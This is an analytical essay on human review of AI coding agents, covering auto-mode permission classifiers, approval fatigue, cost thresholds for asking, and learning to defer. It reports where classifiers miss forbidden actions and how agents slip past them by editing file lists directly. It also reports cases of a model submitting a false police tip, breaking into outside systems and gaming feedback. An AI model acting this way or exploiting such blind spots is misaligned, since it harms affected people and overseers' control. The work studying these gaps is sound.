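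An agent's request to run a command is also a recommendation, and it usually comes from a system that has been right many times before, so reviewers may trust it too much. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they won't fix this overtrust, because those reviewers need a reason to form their own opinion first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think before they could rely on it, for example by asking for their own decision first. People also liked those designs least, so a company that tuned its approval screen to user feedback would probably remove them.

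Many Claude Code users turned off some or all of the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off entirely. A fair comparison with auto mode has to account for this, because prompting too often can lead users to turn off review altogether.

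If people were asked only about suspicious actions, they would see fewer prompts, and a larger share would deserve their attention. If five of 1,000 commands were dangerous, a classifier that flags 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones would flag about 4.5 dangerous commands and 4 safe ones. The person would see eight or nine prompts instead of 1,000, and more than half would be for dangerous commands. The two rates come from different tests, so a real classifier may not achieve both. Cursor's classifier gives some idea of the effect in practice. It blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and the agent usually then finds another way. Only about 7% of chats in the mode that uses the classifier interrupt the user.

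### When a person and an AI decide together

The largest review of people working with AI suggests that adding a person often makes decisions worse than leaving them to the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

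The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task seem to know better when to trust the AI.

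The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most concerned one-off decisions with older systems, so the averages are weak evidence about supervising an agent for an afternoon. The results with planted commands still fit the pattern. The classifier was far better than the testers at that task, and giving the testers the final say would have lost most of its advantage. People add something where they know more than the AI does, and with coding agents, they often know more about what they themselves want.

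### What the classifier lets through

Anthropic's own figures from March 2026 are less favorable to auto mode than the August experiment. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted at the company while trying to be helpful. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

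The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set contains only mistakes that somebody noticed, so we don't know how often the classifier catches the others. We also can't use the set to compare people with the classifier, because many of the cases were included because a person caught them. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

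In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent would overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something.

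Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files, many of which left the limits of the task unclear. One was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them on things it had no permission to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%.

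The classifier never examined 51 of the 115 forbidden actions it missed. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without a check, because people can inspect and reverse such edits later. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly, which led to these 51 misses. Of the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it blocked 27 of 91 forbidden ones (30%) and 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%), so a block on these tasks did not indicate that the action was forbidden.

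The test mostly measured whether the checker could enforce rules it had never been given, so this result doesn't prove that auto mode hardly works. A follow-up in November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. The checkers missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) in Claude Code, 78 of 84 (93%) in OpenAI's Codex, and 28 of 35 (80%) in Alibaba's Qwen Code. But 132 of these 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the checker that.

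The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated whose objects the agent could change, in which environment and for which part of the software. The checkers judged the same actions again, and their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. They also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

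Using stronger models as checkers didn't give the same improvement. Codex missed 77 of the 84 forbidden actions with its usual checker and 82 with a more capable one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give detailed verdicts and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, its false alarms on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. The checkers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's usual one missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs under the original requests.

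| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Dangerous or forbidden actions | Missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053, all blatant | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, real cases | 52, all noticed by someone | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, unclear requests | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, unclear requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | The same 24 | 8% | 2% |

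A single detection rate for auto mode therefore means little without a description of the mistakes. If a share *w* of an agent's dangerous actions is blatant and the rest come from unclear requests, the overall miss rate is

miss rate = w × 11% + (1 − w) × 54%

The classifier misses about 15% of dangerous actions if *w* is 90%, and about 33% if *w* is 50%. Nobody has published a value of *w* for ordinary use, and it will differ between a hobbyist's website and a bank's servers.

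The mix of blatant and subtle mistakes can also change as an agent learns, which changes the share that a human or software reviewer catches. For example, a person might catch 60% of an agent's blatant mistakes and 10% of its subtle ones. If the agent makes 50 of each, the person catches 35 of 100. Training on the person's refusals might then cut the blatant mistakes to 10 but leave the subtle ones at 50, since the person seldom objects to those. The person now catches 11 of 60. Fewer mistakes get through than before, but the detection rate has fallen from 35% to 18% even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

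None of these tests shows how well a person would do on the unclear requests. The testers in the August experiment judged blatant commands in projects that weren't theirs, and the two studies of unclear requests had no human reviewers. A project's owner might immediately recognise that a job belongs to a colleague, or might approve cancelling it along with everything else. An experiment that planted plausible mistakes in developers' own work would be more useful than any existing one.

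### Plans, commands and hidden effects

Anthropic infers that people examine plans more closely than commands, because they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of commands. That is probably right, but not every rejection catches a mistake, since a user may reject a sound plan because they have thought of something better or want to add a detail. Plans may also be worse than commands on average, because Claude writes them before it knows much about the problem.

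Still, there are good reasons to expect people to be better at reviewing plans than commands. The user sees a plan once, in ordinary language, after stopping to read. It mostly concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier. Commands interrupt the user during other work, perhaps sixty times a day, and judging one may require knowing what an obscure option does.

The results from Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the work between people and a classifier. A person reading a plan to delete old files can add "only mine, and nothing in production", and the classifier can then apply that rule to every command without tiring. The researchers took their rules from the answer key, so each one was correct and complete, but in practice people will forget some limits and state others badly. The classifier also has to enforce the rules it is given. In one run, Codex's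 checker correctly rated 30 moderate-risk actions as having little or no authorisation from the user but approved 16 of them anyway, usually citing small or reversible effects.

Sometimes a harmful command looks harmless to a reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to deploy a project with a particular tool. The agent runs the tool, which also overwrites the project's source code. In a second case, a command for updating a database also deletes three tables. Auto mode, with a substitute model as its classifier, allowed both commands. A person who read only the commands would have had no better grounds to refuse them.

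*Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in a sandbox first and showing the reviewer what changed. The reviewer in its tests was a model, but people could benefit at least as much. The typical report was less than a kilobyte, while the full record of what the command did was more than 60 kilobytes. "This will delete three tables" is also much easier to judge than the name of a script.

A sandbox won't expose every hidden effect. Willison imagines a software package with instructions to download some model files before running its tests. The download program actually sends the user's data to an attacker, but each step looks like ordinary work. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

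### Do experienced users supervise better?

Experienced users of Claude Code switch off approvals more often than new users, but they also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this to mean that they still supervise by watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same figures, saying that experienced users grant more freedom "but don't intervene much more often".

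In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If these shares are the same for new and experienced users, new users interrupt to add missing context or correct Claude in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction no matter how well the user supervises.

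Watching Claude work is probably better than approving each action when a mistake takes time to develop. A user who sees Claude rebuilding the wrong part of a program can stop it after two minutes, while someone approving the edits one by one might find each reasonable. Watching is worse for a single destructive command, because the files are gone before the user has finished reading the line. But the results with planted commands suggest that approval prompts stopped few destructive commands, so users who switched the prompts off may have given up less protection than it appears.

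Anthropic counted interruptions but not the mistakes that people missed, so it is still unknown whether experienced users are safer overall. On its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Reviewing each step gets harder as the number of steps grows, so people tend to be less involved in long jobs, where an early mistake can affect more of the later work.

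Claude makes up for some of this by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that Claude may ask at the wrong moments. Asking more questions can also be a way of gaming feedback, as it was with Composer.

### Mistakes found months later

Someone may still find a mistake afterwards when nobody checks an action beforehand. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several mistakes that its staff found this way, including cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the details of one. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen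 web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there to say that it might have information about a case.

The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip, which had never reached them, marked as spam in the site's records.

Anthropic says that the incidents it reported had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the false tip, but Anthropic's reviewers weren't the reason. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives could have spent weeks on it, or questioned someone, before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed. A person who saw the form before the model submitted it would only have had to notice that the model was entering false information on a real website.

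A mistake can also recur while review is delayed. An agent that completes 10,000 tasks a day and makes a certain error once in every 10,000 would make it about 81 times before a review with the same delay found the first one.

Late reviews can miss things too. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a faulty set-up left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found those three but overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Staff noticed that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

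Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Reading them at a minute each would have taken one person about 77 working years. A company of this size that reviews actions afterwards therefore also has to rely on a model to find the mistakes, and someone has to measure what share of them it catches.

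If the agent is still learning, a late discovery is also harder to use. In 81 days, a five-hour training cycle like Composer's could produce almost 390 new versions. The mistake would come from a version no longer in use, so the reviewer would still have to check whether the current version makes it too.

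## When acting without review is better than asking

Asking a person to check an action takes time, and the person may miss the mistake anyway. For many actions, accepting an occasional error is better than asking every time. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the probability *p* that the action is wrong, the harm *H* a wrong action would do, the probability *d* that the reviewer catches the mistake, and the value *c* of the time a review takes.

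If the agent acts alone, the average loss is pH. A review costs *c* and still lets through a share 1 − d of the wrong actions, so the average loss with review is c + p(1 − d)H. Review is the cheaper option when

p × d × H > c

Dividing by dH gives the review threshold, the probability of error above which an action is worth reviewing:

p* = c / (dH)

Suppose a review takes $2 of someone's time and a mistake does $500 of damage. If the reviewer stops 90% of mistakes, asking is worthwhile when the AI's error rate is above 0.44%. If the reviewer stops 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold rises to 2.9%. With the same poor reviewer, the threshold is 0.029%, or about one error in 3,400 actions, if a mistake would do $50,000 of damage. If a mistake would do only $10 of damage, the threshold is 147%, so asking is never worthwhile.

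Reviewers also refuse good actions, and the agent may have to wait for an answer. Let *W* be the cost of the delay, *f* the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and *B* the loss from each of those. The threshold becomes

p* = (c + W + fB) / (dH + fB)

If the delay costs $3 and the reviewer blocks 2% of good actions, losing $50 each time, the threshold for a $500 mistake rises from 0.44% to 1.3% with the good reviewer and from 2.9% to 8.7% with the poor one.

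Delay is often the largest of these costs. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. The cost also depends on which other agents are waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, and proves that no ranking of questions computed separately for each agent is always best. An agent with other work to do sometimes does better by asking early, because the person can answer while it keeps working. In simulations, a method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

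The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the company's records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%, because each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there. At some point the agent should stop looking and ask.

### What a poor reviewer changes

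A poor reviewer raises the threshold, so the agent should ask less often. But that doesn't make the action any safer. Here is the average loss per action when 1% of actions are wrong and a review costs $2:

| | Mistake costs $500 | Mistake costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $5.00 | $500 |
| Reviewer who stops 13.6% | $6.32 | $434 |
| Reviewer who stops 90% | $2.50 | $52 |

In the first column, the poor reviewer costs more than they save, so the agent should act alone. The company could still halve its losses by finding the better reviewer, and could justify paying them up to $4.50 per action. In the second column, the poor reviewer is worth having, but the company still loses an average of $434 per action, so it should forbid the action unless it brings in more than that. With the better reviewer, the company could allow the same action if it brought in more than about $53.

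The threshold only compares asking with acting without asking, and doing nothing may be better than either. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) includes this third option. It describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar by itself if it was high. Each boundary is the probability at which two options have the same expected value, so the boundaries move when those values change, such as when the user is busy or in a hurry. Cursor's 25% threshold for showing a suggestion comes from the same sort of comparison, but without the option to ask.

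### Rejection and deferral

The threshold is a version of an older rule. In 1970, C. K. Chow studied programs that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and may refuse to classify a difficult case. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the modern form of Chow's rule, which is to reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it doesn't matter whether the program is 88% or 96% sure, since both are on the same side of the threshold. So in practice, a manager with a threshold of 0.44% doesn't have to find out whether the true error rate is 0.01% or 0.1%.

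Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to rejection, as if the reviewer did equally well on every case. This corresponds to d = 1 in the review threshold. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed loss with the reviewer's expected loss on each case, and called the result learning to defer. They imagine a program that detects skin cancer but is bad at recognising a type without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it should pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its uncertainty.

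Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when only accuracy matters, a model should defer if its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. They also explain why training the model first and adding the deferral rule later can be a mistake. A simple model trained to handle every case may do badly on all of them, when it could have specialised in the cases the expert finds hard.

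An agent that asks for approval differs a little from these systems, because the person usually just allows or blocks its action instead of redoing the work. The lesson still applies, because a reviewer's detection rate varies with the kind of action. An agent that relies on a single average rate can end up asking a person about exactly the decisions that person gets wrong.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

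The tasks an agent fails are often hard for its reviewer too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tested a junior coding model that could pass tasks to a senior one. The senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks the junior failed, so asking could fix at most 56% of the junior's failures, however well it chose when to ask. The test covered one pair of models, and another pair's failures might overlap more or less.

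The formula should therefore use the detection rate for mistakes that actually reach the reviewer. Among the planted commands that Anthropic's classifier missed, that rate was about 5%, which raises the threshold for a $500 mistake from 2.9% to 7.7%. A company that wants a useful second reviewer should look for one that misses different mistakes from the first.

Approval fatigue also raises the threshold. At the testers' detection rates, it rises from 2.4% early in a session to 8% after 50 prompts for a $500 mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which targeted review caught about 15% more real problems than reviewing everything, at the same rate of false alarms.

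### When the agent misjudges its own errors

An agent that decides for itself when to ask must estimate *p*, and as in the off-switch game, overconfidence makes it act when it should ask. If its true error rate is 1% but it estimates 0.3%, which is below the good reviewer's threshold for a $500 mistake, it loses twice as much on average as it would by asking. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were known, and that later researchers found the rule worked poorly when the estimates were badly off.

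Overconfidence is hard for a manager to notice. In the simulations in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the junior agent asked for help less often as more of its wrong answers came with high confidence. A manager who saw only the falling number of questions might think the agent was improving.

Language models are not good at deciding when to act and when to ask by default. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions from real records, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and worked out the accuracy at which it would hand over half its decisions. This ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two others, which would hand over most decisions even if their predictions were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. When the researchers withheld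 the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

Averages can hide this problem. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low on one kind of loan decision and 27 points too high on one kind of content moderation.

The calculation is easy to teach. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, so asking was the right choice whenever their accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases by default and 87% when it also had more time to reason. A small model trained on worked examples of the calculation chose correctly nearly every time, including on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. But when it wasn't told its accuracy, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time, because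 training hadn't taught it to estimate how often it was wrong and it made up a figure.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) found the same weakness in six small open models that had to diagnose why a simulated robot arm had failed. Relative to a retry, a wrong repair carried ten times the penalty and a question to a person carried three times. The person gave the right answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% and a wrong one 5%. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is as large as the penalty for a wrong repair, the robot should never ask.

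None of the six models adjusted properly to the price. Three asked every time or nearly every time at every price, while another asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the price was low. One model gave its confidence as 50% for every failed grasp, and another gave 100%, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and ignore the model's stated confidence. That is clearly right for these models. A stronger model might give more useful estimates, but its developer would have to measure its accuracy to find out.

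A badly judged question can also waste the reviewer's help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five essential details from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The leading models in spring 2026 completed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the details, but only 4–24% when they had to work out what to ask. The scoring is strict, since missing one detail means failing the task, and an agent that finds 80% of the details would find all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. Even so, the models missed many details. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them and GPT-5.3-Codex about 14%. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its results.

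### Trial without Error

If people can't review every action, they could train a program to do it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with programs that learned to play Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action they considered catastrophic. The system replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the learning program. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It took over the reviewing while the first program went on learning at full speed.

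The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, the player must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the players still learned to play well. In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped other players, including one that they had trained to seek out the forbidden area.

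Players that received large penalties for catastrophes, but weren't blocked from causing them, never stopped causing them. In Pong this was because the player kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Other agents that keep learning can forget in the same way, which is a reason to leave the block in place after an agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

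Road Runner went less well. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but a player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating that level. An early Blocker worked until the player had seen 16 million frames. The player then learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, which the Blocker apparently didn't recognise as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels, which cut the death rate to a twentieth. The final rate was 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but that is still 100 deaths per million frames.

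The method also needs a lot of human time:

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about four and a half hours at 0.8 seconds per observation, because the agent was a beginner and attempted a catastrophe in one of every 166 observations. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one in about 100,000, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. For a more complex game, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year. So the safer an agent already is, the longer it takes to teach a reviewer to recognize its mistakes. The person overseeing the agent also has to be fast enough to intervene, which isn't possible in many real tasks.

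Later robotics research made more use of each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes methods in which the robot asks for help when a situation is new or risky. It also describes a method that treats the moment a person takes over as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be good. The paper's own method trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

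### Harm that nobody can undo

People can review an action afterwards if they can reverse it. Let *u* be the total loss when someone catches a mistake later and undoes it. If the later reviewer is just as good, acting and reporting costs

c + p(1 − d)H + pdu

while asking first costs c + W + p(1 − d)H. Asking first is therefore better when

p > W / (du)

Suppose an agent wants to delete some files, waiting for an answer costs $3, and the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes. If restoring the files from a backup costs $20, the agent should delete them without asking and report it, as long as the chance of error is below 17%. If there is no backup and the files are worth $500, the limit drops to 0.67%. Making a backup may therefore help more than making the agent more accurate.

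Irreparable harm also undermines learning by trial and error, because the agent can't recover and do better next time. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 actions without one is 0.999^1000, or 37%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for ever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero.

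This result applies to mathematical models with a reliable mentor, and it doesn't justify ceasing to check a coding agent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the work to the total amount of irreversible damage. Ordinary learning theory allows total losses to keep growing as long as the average shrinks, but here the total must shrink towards zero as the agent's planned period of work gets longer.

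### Small harms that add up

Repeated actions can each fall below the threshold and still do a lot of damage in total. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software agents that managed meetings for a research group. One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. If each postponement cost the group $1.50 and a review cost $2, reviewing any single postponement would have cost more than it saved, but all the postponements together would have cost about $75.

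The remedy is to review such actions in batches. If someone can check a summary of *n* similar actions for the price of one review, it pays when

n > c / (pdH)

If each action has a 1% chance of an error that causes $20 of harm, and a review detects 90% of errors, a $2 review is worthwhile after every 12 actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly proposes that the software coordinating a group of agents should call for a person when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual.

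Errors can also build on each other, for example when an agent writes a wrong figure into a report and then relies on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm of an unreviewed action rise with the share *a* of actions that nobody reviews. If *h* is the expected harm of an isolated error-prone action (pH) and β sets how quickly errors spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is

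a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

as long as this is between 0 and 1. Suppose a review costs $2 and an unreviewed action does $0.60 of harm on average. If errors didn't spread, it would be best to review nothing. With β = 1.5, it is best to review about 22% of actions. The model treats reviewers as perfect and all actions as alike, so it can't tell a company which 22% to choose. The sensible choice is the actions with the highest p × d × H.

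### When waiting is the greater danger

Sometimes harm occurs while the agent waits for review. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that an attacker is copying customer data, and wants to disconnect the server. The theft would cost $1,000 a minute, and disconnecting the server by mistake would cost $5,000. If the agent acts at once, the average loss is 0.2 × 5,000 = $1,000. If it waits for a perfect reviewer, the average loss is 0.8 × 1,000 = $800 per minute. Asking is better only if the reviewer answers within 75 seconds.

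*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an approval step with no exceptions can become unsafe. This also applies when an agent is repairing its own mistake. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared agents that had to limit harm after the fact, and were told that speed might matter most when the harm needed immediate action. One person preferred an agent partly because it had promptly deleted a false post.

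An emergency exception is also an obvious target for attackers, who can get an agent to skip review by convincing it that there is an emergency. Companies should therefore decide in advance what the agent may do in an emergency, and choose reversible steps, such as disconnecting a server rather than wiping it.

For ordinary delays, the system needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. The meeting agents that Scerri and colleagues studied at first waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let the agents decide after five minutes, and one wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. They eventually let the agents postpone a meeting by 15 minutes, tell everyone and ask again. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends passing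 an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. The safe default for a deletion is to keep the file, but if a server is leaking data, it may be to disconnect the server.

### Sorting actions into four groups

AWS sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies someone, or waits for approval. A company also needs a fourth group for actions the agent must never take.

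1. Estimate the chance of error, the harm, the loss if someone reverses the mistake, and the reviewer's detection rate for this kind of action.
2. Work out the average cost of acting alone, of acting and reporting, and of asking first.
3. Pick the cheapest. If even that costs more than the action is worth on average, forbid the action.

In the invented examples below, a review costs $2, waiting costs $3, and the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes and never blocks a good action.

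| Action and its benefit | Chance of error | Harm | Loss if reversed | Act | Act and report | Ask first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a project file ($2) | 2% | $5 | $1 | $0.10 | $2.03 | $5.01 | Act |
| Edit a shared budget ($20) | 3% | $400 | $10 | $12 | $3.47 | $6.20 | Act and report |
| Pay a new supplier ($40) | 1% | $5,000 | Can't reverse | $50 | $52 | $10 | Ask first |
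| Delete the only copy of a customer database ($30) | 1% | $1,000,000 | Can't reverse | $10,000 | $10,002 | $1,005 | Never |

If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, two results change. Reporting the budget edit now costs $12.41, slightly more than acting alone, so the agent should make the edit without reporting it. Asking about the payment costs $48, which is more than the payment is worth, so the agent shouldn't make the payment.

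Small errors in these estimates matter only near a boundary. The budget edit could have an error rate from about 0.5% to 33% and still belong in the same group, as long as it was still worth making. The payment is more sensitive to such errors because its harm is so much larger than its benefit.

People should decide which actions an agent may take without review, and software outside the agent should enforce those decisions. Otherwise an overconfident agent could classify its own actions as needing no review. AWS recommends checking each action against the company's rules before the agent can carry it out. Those decisions won't cover new kinds of action, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes novel, irreversible and low-confidence actions among those that still need human review.

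That paper also recommends a limit on how many requests each reviewer handles. When requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The company can plant known mistakes among the requests to measure what share the reviewers catch. If that share has fallen, the company should sort the actions again, starting with those that can do the most harm.

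## How much evidence justifies less review, and what each update does to it

The review threshold is the error rate below which an agent can reasonably act alone, but managers rarely know an agent's true error rate. They usually have only a record of its past actions, and the rarer the failures, the longer that record has to be to estimate the rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each action, and the actions are independent of each other. The chance of *n* actions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If a given failure rate would make a clean record less than 5% likely, the clean record rules out that rate with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives, to a good approximation,

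p < 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A manager who checks 300 actions and finds no mistakes can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. For a $500 mistake and a reviewer who stops 90% of errors, the threshold is 0.44%, so 300 actions aren't enough. For a $50,000 mistake and a reviewer who stops 13.6% of errors, the threshold is 0.029%, and the agent would need about 10,200 actions without a mistake to show that its failure rate is below that.

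That number holds only if someone notices every failure. If the reviewer notices a share *d* of failures, a clean record shows only that d × p is below 3/n. With *d* at 13.6%, the manager needs 10,200 / 0.136, or about 75,000 actions.

Surprisingly, a better reviewer wouldn't shorten the wait. The threshold is c / (dH), where *c* is the cost of a review and *H* is the harm of a mistake. If we use it as the failure rate to rule out, the number of clean reviewed actions needed is

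n = 3H / c

The number of reviewed actions needed to justify less review doesn't depend on the reviewer's detection rate. A better reviewer notices more failures but is also worth keeping when the AI's error rate is lower, and these two effects cancel out. If a review costs $2 and a mistake costs $50,000, the number is 75,000. Those reviews cost $150,000, three times the harm of one mistake.

The reviewer does affect what we can conclude about the agent from the record. After 75,000 clean actions, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.029% with the poor reviewer, but only 0.0044% with the good one.

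An agent with a true failure rate of 0.01%, about a third of the limit, has only a 36% chance of completing 10,200 actions without a failure. One failure raises the required number of actions to about 16,000, and two raise it to about 21,000. The manager has to count those failures, because restarting from zero after each one will eventually produce a failure-free run even from an agent that fails too often.

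The record must also include enough of the kind of action that would go unreviewed. If only 1% of the 10,200 actions were deletions, the manager has seen 102 deletions and can rule out only deletion failure rates above 2.9%. Mistakes can also cluster. An agent that misunderstands a request may get every command in that session wrong, so 10,200 commands from 100 sessions may provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trials.

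### A record older than the system

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day needs about ten days to build a record of 10,200 actions. If its model gets an update every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, that record covers about 49 checkpoints, with about 208 actions from each.

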